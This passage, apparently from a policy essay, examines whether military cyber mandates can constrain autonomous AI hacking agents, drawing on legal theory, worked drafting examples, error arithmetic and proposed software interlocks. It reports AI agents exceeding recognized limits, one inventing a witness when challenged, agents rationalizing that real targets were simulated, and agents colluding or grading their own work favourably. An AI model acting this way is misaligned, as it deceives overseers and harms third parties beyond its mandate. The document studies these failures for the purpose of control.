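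The exposure figures count repeated views of the same record, so they are not numbers of people. Each model attacked each system only once, and Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking. The scoring was also rough, since models with no recorded exposure or unsafe change still lost almost a third of their risk-management points. Ho does not reproduce the full rules of engagement, so it is hard to tell whether the agents broke a clear instruction about sensitive records or never had one.

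Even so, only the pilot tests whether an agent obeys a mandate's limits on effects. An agent could comply with the target list by staying on the approved machine, but still violate the limit on collateral effects by upsetting the chemical balance of a town's water.

### Two testers in an Iowa courthouse

Unclear limits cause trouble for people too. In 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test the security of its buildings and computers. One night that September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse. They set off the alarm, waited for sheriff's deputies, and showed them a letter of authorization.

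The deputies called the officials named in the letter. Then the sheriff arrived and arrested both men, on the grounds that the courthouse belonged to the county and the state had no right to let anyone break into it. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020.

The paperwork named the courthouse, so the dispute was about timing and methods rather than the choice of building. The documents were inconsistent about when the testers could work and which methods they could use. Court officials said they had not intended anyone to force their way into a building, while the testers had read the same documents as permission.

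The sheriff's objection would have stood even if the documents had been clear, because the client had approved a test of a building that someone else owned. Similarly, when a US official approves an intrusion through a rented server in France, even a precise approval does not provide the consent of the French government or the server's owner.

When challenged, the two men stayed where they were, explained what they were doing and named the people who could confirm it. Mythos 5 had no letter like theirs to show when a member of the public challenged its code, and it invented a witness. One pair of testers does not show how people generally behave, but their conduct limited the damage from a badly drafted mandate. An agent that hides its activity removes that protection.

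Experts can disagree about scope even with time to study each action. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had professional testers label 4,897 actions by hacking agents as in or out of scope. The testers' agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Qualified people would therefore disagree about some of an agent's apparent violations.

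### How close were these tests to a state operation?

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all ran their tests with some safeguards off. Anthropic says the protections on its publicly available models would have blocked what its agents did. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how AI models behave for ordinary customers.

They may be more relevant to a military agent. A filter that blocks hacking would also stop an agent from carrying out an authorized operation, so an armed force would need an agent with a much weaker filter or none. It could add its own controls, such as software that blocks connections to certain countries, and train the agent on its own rules.

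Supervision was weak in the tests, and AISI had no system designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and contained it within about an hour. A military team would normally watch an operation more closely, but the US Army wants its planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents to report back as little as possible, which would give up much of that advantage.

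There may also be incidents that nobody has found. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies and agencies that ran the tests, which have an interest in how the public understands those tests. Anthropic and AISI both said they planned independent reviews with METR.

The largest difference between these tests and a state's operation is what the agents knew about their situation. Anthropic's agents were told in their instructions that nothing around them was real, and AISI's were working in an exercise. A state would presumably tell its agent that the targets were real and that mistakes could hurt people. That might make the agent more careful, but the Hugging Face attack is a reason not to count on it. None of these tests gave an agent a mandate like a state's, with a list of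 permitted countries, a no-strike list and an officer to call when it reached an unexpected machine.

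## Can a mandate be written precisely enough to bind an agent that chooses its own path?

A mandate can bind such an agent only in part. Even a vaguely worded mandate can establish who is accountable for an AI agent's acts. A mandate can also keep the agent out of most forbidden systems if it lists every system the agent may enter and separate software enforces the list. But no wording can settle every judgment about harm in advance, because those judgments depend on facts the agent discovers during the operation. When the agent reaches an unlisted machine, the mandate can let the agent decide, forbid entry (which may make the mission fail), or refer the decision to a person (which takes time).

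### Responsibility, guidance and prevention

A mandate can bind an agent in three senses. It can determine who is responsible for what the agent does, guide the agent to choose differently, or prevent a forbidden act whatever the agent decides. Speed limits bind drivers in all three senses. The law makes a speeding driver liable, signs persuade most drivers to slow down, and a limiter in a truck's engine stops it from exceeding a set speed even if the driver wants to.

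Armed forces have mostly relied on responsibility and guidance to control human operators, who can read an order and know they may be punished for ignoring it. Nobody can punish an AI agent, so the threat of punishment can deter only the people around it. Guidance is also less reliable for agents, because some in the 2026 incidents recognized a limit and carried on. Prevention therefore matters more for agents than it did for people.

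*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that a reviewer could list everything an older hacking tool might do, and that the tool's settings and target specification limited its impact. For example, a scanner set to one range of addresses scanned only that range. An agent's possible actions are too varied to list, and its choices are hard to explain even afterwards. The paper also warns that responsibility is spread among users, model providers, toolmakers and others. A mandate can counter this by naming the officer who accepts the risk of whatever route the agent chooses.

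The kind of precision a mandate needs depends on how it is meant to bind the agent. A court can apply a phrase like "reasonable care" after the event, once the facts are known, but an agent has to apply it during the operation with whatever facts it has. Software that blocks forbidden acts needs something a computer can check, such as an address, a time or a number.

### Why general words leave gaps

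In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but its words do not settle whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He later called this kind of uncertainty "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who thought that every definition leaves some possible cases undecided. The word "server", for example, was clearer before cloud companies began moving virtual servers from one machine to another.

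Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, questioned whether words alone could settle even Hart's clear cases. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule excludes it without knowing what the rule is for.

An order such as "do not enter medical systems" has both problems. It clearly covers a hospital's patient records, but it is unclear whether it covers a pharmacy's ordering system or the payroll of a military clinic. The controller for the air conditioning in the hospital's server room would not ordinarily be called a medical system, but shutting it down could defeat the purpose of the order within an hour.

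Telling the agent the purpose as well would help with the air conditioning, but it would also give the agent a way to argue around the words. In two of Anthropic's test runs, an agent reasoned that a real company must be part of the exercise. An agent told to protect patients might similarly decide that a hospital server with only billing records is not protected. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) suggests that Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law, which may differ from what its drafters intended. That is a sensible test for a judge who hears both sides, but an agent in the middle of an intrusion has nobody to argue the other side. A drafter could let the agent use the purpose to refuse an act that the words permit, but never to justify one that they forbid.

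Hart's argument is also modest. He was answering the legal realists, who he thought exaggerated the law's uncertainty because they concentrated on difficult appeals. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, admitted the sample was skewed. Llewellyn compared the place of litigated cases among all disputes to that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" in normal life. Most steps in an intrusion are probably routine too, such as reading a file on a machine that planners already know.

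Open texture does little to stop courts from holding someone responsible, because they routinely fill such gaps. It does make a mandate less useful as guidance in doubtful cases. Its effect on prevention is easy to miss, because blocking software applies whatever boundary its programmers chose without detecting that a case is doubtful.

### How much should officials decide in advance?

Economists of law treat precision as having costs and benefits. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. A rule might list the substances a factory may not release into the water supply, while a standard would forbid releasing "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide later which ones qualify. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are more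 likely to follow a rule if they can find out at little cost what it requires.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, adds that the level of detail is a separate choice from whether to use a rule or a standard, since a rule can be crude and a court can apply a standard in fine detail. More detail is worth having when harm varies widely from one act to another and information is easy to get. Harm does vary widely between machines on a network, but information about them is often hard to get.

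AI agents strengthen the case for rules in one respect, because the effort of writing a rule is easier to justify when it governs many acts, and an agent may take thousands of steps or run in many copies. Spending a month on a careful list makes more sense for a hundred agents than for one human team. Standards are also somewhat less effective at guiding agents. In Kaplow's analysis, people learn what the law requires because they will be penalized for breaking it, but an agent faces no penalty. A standard can still be used to judge whether the agent's commander behaved properly, but only after the harm has happened.

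Rules tend to cover too much or too little. A no-strike list of hospital addresses would leave out a clinic that opened last week and might still protect one that closed last year. The omission matters especially for prevention, because software enforcing the list would let the agent into the new clinic's systems.

### What contracts leave out

A mandate resembles a contract in which one party instructs another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the ideal as a "complete contingent contract", which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. The paper argues that writing one is routinely impossible. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

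Most of the reasons they give have close parallels in a cyber mandate.

| Why a contract is incomplete | A parallel in a cyber mandate |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Planners do not know which machines the agent will find |
| More detail costs more than it is worth | Describing every plausible route would delay the operation |
| A court could not verify an important fact | From inside a server, nobody can tell what the host government knows |
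| The parties expect to learn more and renegotiate | The commander plans to extend the list after reconnaissance |
| The parties leave a gap for someone else to fill | The agent must ask a duty officer about unlisted machines |

The last two gaps are deliberate. A commander who knows little at the start may do better with a short order and a plan for revising it than with a long order full of guesses. Gaps therefore matter less if the mandate specifies who fills each one.

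People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield feared that an AI system would lack this background. In their example, a system that OpenAI had rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled to collect points without finishing the race. Their argument is now partly out of date, because current agents have learned a great deal about law and custom from text. Mythos 5, for example, recognized that publishing harmful software would be wrong before it persuaded itself that the internet was not real. Agents today often know the unwritten terms, but it is difficult to get them to act on those terms reliably.

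This affects guidance most. A military can still hold a commander responsible when orders are incomplete, and a commander who knowingly left a dangerous gap in them may be easier to blame.

### When every step is allowed

A mandate can also fail even when the agent obeys it at every step. Suppose an order lets an agent restart any of six servers because restarting one causes only a two-minute pause. The agent restarts all six at once, and the network they jointly run stays down for a day. The order allowed each restart, although nobody had approved a day-long outage.

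Running several copies of an agent makes this more likely. If each of ten agents may delete up to 100 files, together they could erase an archive of 1,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for turning legal limits into software, suggests setting ceilings for a whole group of agents as well as for each one. A group ceiling would work for things that software can count, such as deleted files, but it would not have caught the six restarts unless someone had realized that the servers depended on each other.

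An order could reduce the problem by stating the largest total effect the commander accepts. This limit would give the agent better guidance and make responsibility clearer, but enforcing it automatically would require software that predicts how effects combine.

### Do people do any better?

Human operators improvise too. Military commanders often issue a "commander's intent", a short statement of the purpose and desired result, so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. None of the public texts discussed in earlier sections requires a mandate to list every step the operator will take. If governments accept this for people, it may seem unfair to demand more detail in mandates for AI agents.

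The comparison between AI agents and human subordinates is persuasive about responsibility, since a commander answers for the unit's operations in either case. It is less persuasive about guidance, because a statement of intent works when subordinates share the commander's unstated assumptions and work slowly enough for a lawyer to follow. The AI Security Institute relied on similar assumptions when it left obvious prohibitions out of its instructions, but some agents did not share them. Armed forces also had less need to prevent violations in advance when their operators were a few dozen people who could lose their careers for committing them.

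A closed list of systems is a better answer to the case against precision, because the drafter does not have to foresee the agent's methods. An order to "enter only these 12 systems" rules out every other system, whether the agent uses a stolen password, a forged software update or a technique that nobody has invented yet. The drafter does have to know which systems the mission will need, and the list will not limit harm that spreads from a listed system to others.

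Computers can also check whether a target is on a list. The simplest way is to send all of the agent's traffic through a software gateway that blocks connections to unlisted addresses. This works well for the first machine the agent reaches. But once the agent controls that machine, it can connect from there to another, and the gateway will detect only the permitted connection to the first.

A better check would examine each command before the agent sends it. It could stop an instruction to log in to an unlisted server, although it might miss a script that picks its destination while running. The hardest case is an agent that copies itself onto the enemy's machines, as the US Army's slides for ECHOTRIBBLE describe. Each copy would have to carry the check and run it on hardware that the enemy controls. As an agent moves further from its own side's computers, enforcing the list depends more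 on the agent's own compliance.

### One order, drafted three ways

Suppose two states are at war. A commander wants to disable a server that the enemy army uses to schedule fuel deliveries, and to keep it down for 24 hours while an offensive begins. Lawyers have confirmed that the server is a lawful target. Planners consider three versions of the order:

- Listed systems: "Disable the logistics server for 24 hours. Enter only the 12 systems in the annex."
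- Permitted effects: "Stop the army's fuel scheduling for 24 hours. Do not interrupt any civilian service or delete any civilian data."
- Permitted methods: "Disable the logistics server for 24 hours. You may scan networks, log in with passwords you find, exploit the five software flaws in the annex, and stop services."

The agent finds an army mail server that is on the planners' list, and a rented server at a hosting company in a neutral state that offers a quick way in. It obtains the working password of a civilian contractor who maintains the logistics server. It also learns that a backup replaces the logistics server ten minutes after it fails, and that this backup holds a hospital's patient records.

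| Discovery | Listed systems | Permitted effects | Permitted methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army mail server on the list | Permits entry, but leaves open what the agent may do there | Permits entry and even shutdown, if no civilian service depends on it | Permits entry if an approved method works |
| Commercial server in a neutral state | Forbids entry | Permits entry if the company's customers lose nothing | Permits entry if an approved method works |
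| Contractor's valid account | Leaves its use open | Permits its use if no civilian service stops | Permits its use |
| Backup shared with a hospital | Forbids entry | Forbids a full shutdown; permits stopping the army's part if the agent can separate it | Permits a full shutdown |

The listed-systems draft gives the clearest answers, but it lists only machines, so it doesn't cover the contractor's account. If the login passes through the contractor's own sign-in server, which isn't listed, two careful readers could disagree about whether the agent has entered that server. Planners can fix this by listing accounts too. They would find it harder to prevent harm that the agent causes without entering any unlisted machine. For example, disabling the logistics server moves the army's work onto the backup, which might slow down the hospital's records.

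The permitted-effects draft handles the backup better than the others, since it lets the agent stop the army's part and leave the hospital's alone. But it also permits entry to the server in the neutral state. Taking control of that server would probably break the law of neutrality, so the agent could follow the order and still put its government in breach. Adding "comply with international law" would help only if the agent found out where the server was and applied the rule correctly. Every permission in this draft also depends on a forecast of what will stop working.

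The permitted-methods draft protects civilians least. It allows the agent to use the contractor's password, which might also open the systems of the contractor's other customers, such as a water company. It also allows the agent to shut down the backup that holds the hospital's records, because stopping services is an approved method. The law of armed conflict would still require precautions, but the agent would have to work them out from its own knowledge. Restrictions on methods are more useful as bans than as lists of what is permitted. A ban on self-spreading code, for example, rules out one kind of disaster, and reviewers can check the agent's tools for such code beforehand.

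Each draft has a different drawback for the commander. Under the list, the agent cannot touch the backup, so fuel scheduling is down for ten minutes instead of 24 hours. The effects draft could allow the full 24-hour outage, but the agent would first have to learn who depends on each machine, and the extra scanning would make it more likely to be discovered. The methods draft lets the agent work quickly until the enemy fixes the five flaws and the contractor changes the password, after which the agent has no approved way into even the listed mail server.

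A combined order would do better: "Enter only the 12 systems and three accounts in the annex. Stop nothing except fuel scheduling. Use no self-spreading code. If you need another system or account, or find civilian data or users, stop and ask the duty officer." The agent could enter the mail server on its own but would have to ask about the other three discoveries. The officer might refuse the neutral server and approve the contractor's account for the logistics server alone. Planners would have to recalculate the expected harm before anyone approved action against the backup. The order would cause three delays, but the commander might still get the 24 hours.

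Planners might try to avoid the delays by adding a category to the list, such as "any server belonging to the enemy army". This would save time by giving the agent back some of the judgment that the list took away. The agent would have to decide, for example, whether a server that the army rents, or one that a contractor runs for it, belongs to the army.

### How small errors add up

An agent with good judgment will still make mistakes if it has to make enough decisions. If it judges each step correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For a mission with 300 such steps, the results are:

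| Correct judgments | Average errors per mission | Missions with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

For 95 percent of 300-judgment missions to be free of errors, the agent could make only one mistake in about 5,850 judgments. Running more copies makes a mistake more likely. If ten copies each make 300 judgments at 99.9 percent accuracy, the chance that none of them makes a mistake is about 5 percent, the same as for a single agent at 99 percent accuracy.

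These accuracy rates are invented, and no public test has measured them for a military agent. They would be hard to measure because professional testers often disagree about whether an action was within scope.

Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that wrongly decides early on that it is in a simulation will probably misjudge many of the steps that follow. In an extreme case, an agent might get all 300 judgments wrong in one mission out of a hundred and none wrong in the other 99. Its average accuracy would still be 99 percent, but 99 percent of missions would have no errors, compared with 5 percent if errors were independent. Because the one bad mission could be a catastrophe, a commander needs to know how errors cluster as well as how often they occur. Copies of the same model probably share weaknesses too, so a hundred of them could make the same mistake at the same time.

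The calculation also treats every step as equally difficult and every error as equally serious, but an unnecessary stop may do no harm. If only 20 of the 300 steps involve a new machine, and the agent gets the others right every time, then 99 percent accuracy on those 20 would leave about 82 percent of missions without an error. A closed list helps in the same way, by replacing many difficult judgments with a simple check.

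A second safeguard can greatly reduce the number of mistakes that go unnoticed. If the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps, and a separate check misses one mistake in ten, only 0.1 percent of steps go wrong unnoticed. That raises the share of missions without an unnoticed mistake from 5 to 74 percent. But Blycha and colleagues warn that multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. They cite studies in which AI agents secretly cooperated and language models gave higher scores to their own work, so they want safeguards to use different models and mechanisms and to be run by different organizations.

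### Rules of engagement as software

The same proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, is the most detailed recent attempt to implement legal limits in software. In the military version, a planner writes an ordinary operation order and attaches coded clauses to its paragraphs. Each clause states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the agent must give. The officer who approves the plan goes on record as the person who set its scope. Rules of engagement and the commander's intent can also become clauses.

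Before the agent acts, a separate component called the legal interlock compares the proposed act with the clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central system for a decision. A coded clause always produces the same result from the same facts, so an investigator can check the decision later. For some kinds of attack, the plan can require approval from both the commander and a legal officer. When a person approves an escalated act, the system carries out only that act.

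The records would make it easier to assign responsibility by showing who approved what, and the interlock would help prevent violations without depending on the agent's good intentions. Machine-learning components may tighten the limits but never loosen them. The same kind of one-way rule would stop an agent from using an order's purpose as an excuse to loosen its limits.

Only part of the combined order could be coded. The 12 systems, the three accounts and the 24-hour limit would all make good clauses, but software cannot recognize "civilian data or users" from an address. Blycha and colleagues leave such questions in ordinary language, for a person or a designated AI model to assess. They leave the legal judgments about proportionality and about distinguishing civilian from military targets to the commander and the legal officer. The interlock would allow the agent to disable the logistics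 server even though this would slow the hospital records, because the agent is not constrained by anything the clauses omit.

The architecture also fits hacking less well than ordinary business. Several of its protections require the organizations on both sides to take part, for example by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, but an enemy army will not check whether an intruder has registered. *Law at the Speed of AI* illustrates a mission plan with a hypothetical search-and-rescue drone that carries a chip to enforce its limits, but an agent running on the enemy's mail server would have no such chip.

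There is little evidence so far of how well the system works. Blycha and colleagues are comparing it with existing controls in simulations, but had not reported results by November 2026. They acknowledge that their claims still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks on the system. They also cite a test of a simpler software layer, which improved all four leading AI models across about 12,600 scored answers. That test concerned advice in the public sector, a much easier setting than a hostile network.

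A commander can set limits of time and area beforehand at which the mission's authority expires automatically. This would suit an agent that rarely reports back, because the agent does not need to transmit anything for the authority to expire. A time limit is easy to enforce on a machine with a reliable clock, but an area limit is harder because the agent may not know which country a server is in.

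### Which safeguards cost time?

The usual objection to safeguards is that AI works too fast for people to supervise. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) argues that machine-speed attacks require comparably fast defenses, and that governments should therefore approve some measures in advance, such as letting a cloud company suspend an agent or revoke its access. These measures would be narrow and reversible, and companies could use them only on systems they control. Entering the systems of an adversary or a third country would still require government authorization.

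This division is sensible, but it is less useful for an offensive agent. A company that suspends a program on its own servers knows those servers and needs no one else's consent. An agent in a foreign network has neither advantage. Reversibility is the part that carries over best. The logistics order could let the agent pause the scheduling software but not erase it, so that a mistake would be easier to undo.

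Offensive operations also need speed less often than defensive ones. Glowing Symphony took months to prepare, and for most of that time waiting an hour for a decision would have made little difference. Waiting is more dangerous once a defender has noticed the intrusion, or when the target is about to move. Officials can prepare for those moments by settling as many questions as possible during reconnaissance.

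Most of the safeguards experts have proposed take time before an operation, when time is less scarce. In August 2026, Bearman's *AI-Cyber Operations*, published in Just Security, set out eight guardrails for companies that use AI in the White House's new program against foreign criminals. In a May report, Bearman's colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had examined agents that can run cyber operations as capably as sophisticated criminal groups. They warned that operators could lose control of such agents because the agents pursue the wrong goals, adversaries exploit them, or several agents interact badly. The table shows what each guardrail and a duty to stop and ask would contribute.

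| Safeguard | What it mainly strengthens | Delay during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on realistic simulated networks | Guidance, by showing how the agent responds to limits | None |
| Certification by senior officials and political leaders | Responsibility | None |
| Real-time monitoring | Prevention, if someone reacts in time | Little, but the signals may reveal the agent |
| A way to intervene or shut the agent down | Prevention, while the link works | None until someone uses it |
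| Tamper-proof logs | Responsibility | Very little |
| A narrower set of targets | Prevention of the riskiest missions | None |
| Stronger penalties for companies | Responsibility | None |
| Stricter reporting when an agent exceeds its limits | Responsibility | Little |
| A duty to stop and ask | Prevention, if software enforces the stop | Minutes or hours each time |

Under certification, senior officials would confirm that a system is fit for use, and political leaders would confirm that using it is appropriate. Congress would learn of each decision, whether approval or refusal, and the reasons for it. It would then be hard to claim that no one had decided to take the risk. But a certificate shows only how the agent behaved in tests, and those tests may not include anything like the shared backup.

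Bearman would limit AI operations to targets for which the benefit clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk of losing control. This would reduce how often anyone takes that risk, but it would not make an agent's path more predictable. "Clearly outweighs" is also a standard in Kaplow's sense, and it would constrain a company more if officials turned it into a list of approved targets before the first operation.

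A duty to stop and ask causes the most delay. Under the August memorandum, a company has to stop only once it discovers that it has exceeded its limits, but the combined order for the logistics server would require the agent to stop before it entered an unlisted machine. If the agent found 20 such machines and each decision took 15 minutes, it would wait five hours in total. Ten such agents would send 200 questions, which one officer would need 50 hours to answer.

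An officer with that many questions would probably start approving them without much thought. Blycha and colleagues therefore limit how often agents may ask. If too many questions arrive, the system narrows the agents' scope or requires a second approver. They admit that no software can guarantee that the officer will decide well. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that human review also does little to stop an operator who wants to break the rules, because anyone can approve an attack on a third party.

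It would be better to ask the officer fewer questions. Planners can forbid cases where the answer is nearly always no, such as hospitals and neutral servers, and approve in advance those where it is nearly always yes. The officer would then have time to think about cases like the contractor's account.

The mandate also has to state what happens if nobody answers the agent's request for approval. An order that lets the agent continue after 30 minutes of silence leaves the decision to the agent, and an enemy could cause that silence by jamming the link. If the order requires the agent to withdraw instead, a broken connection may end the mission, but the agent still may not exceed its limits without approval.
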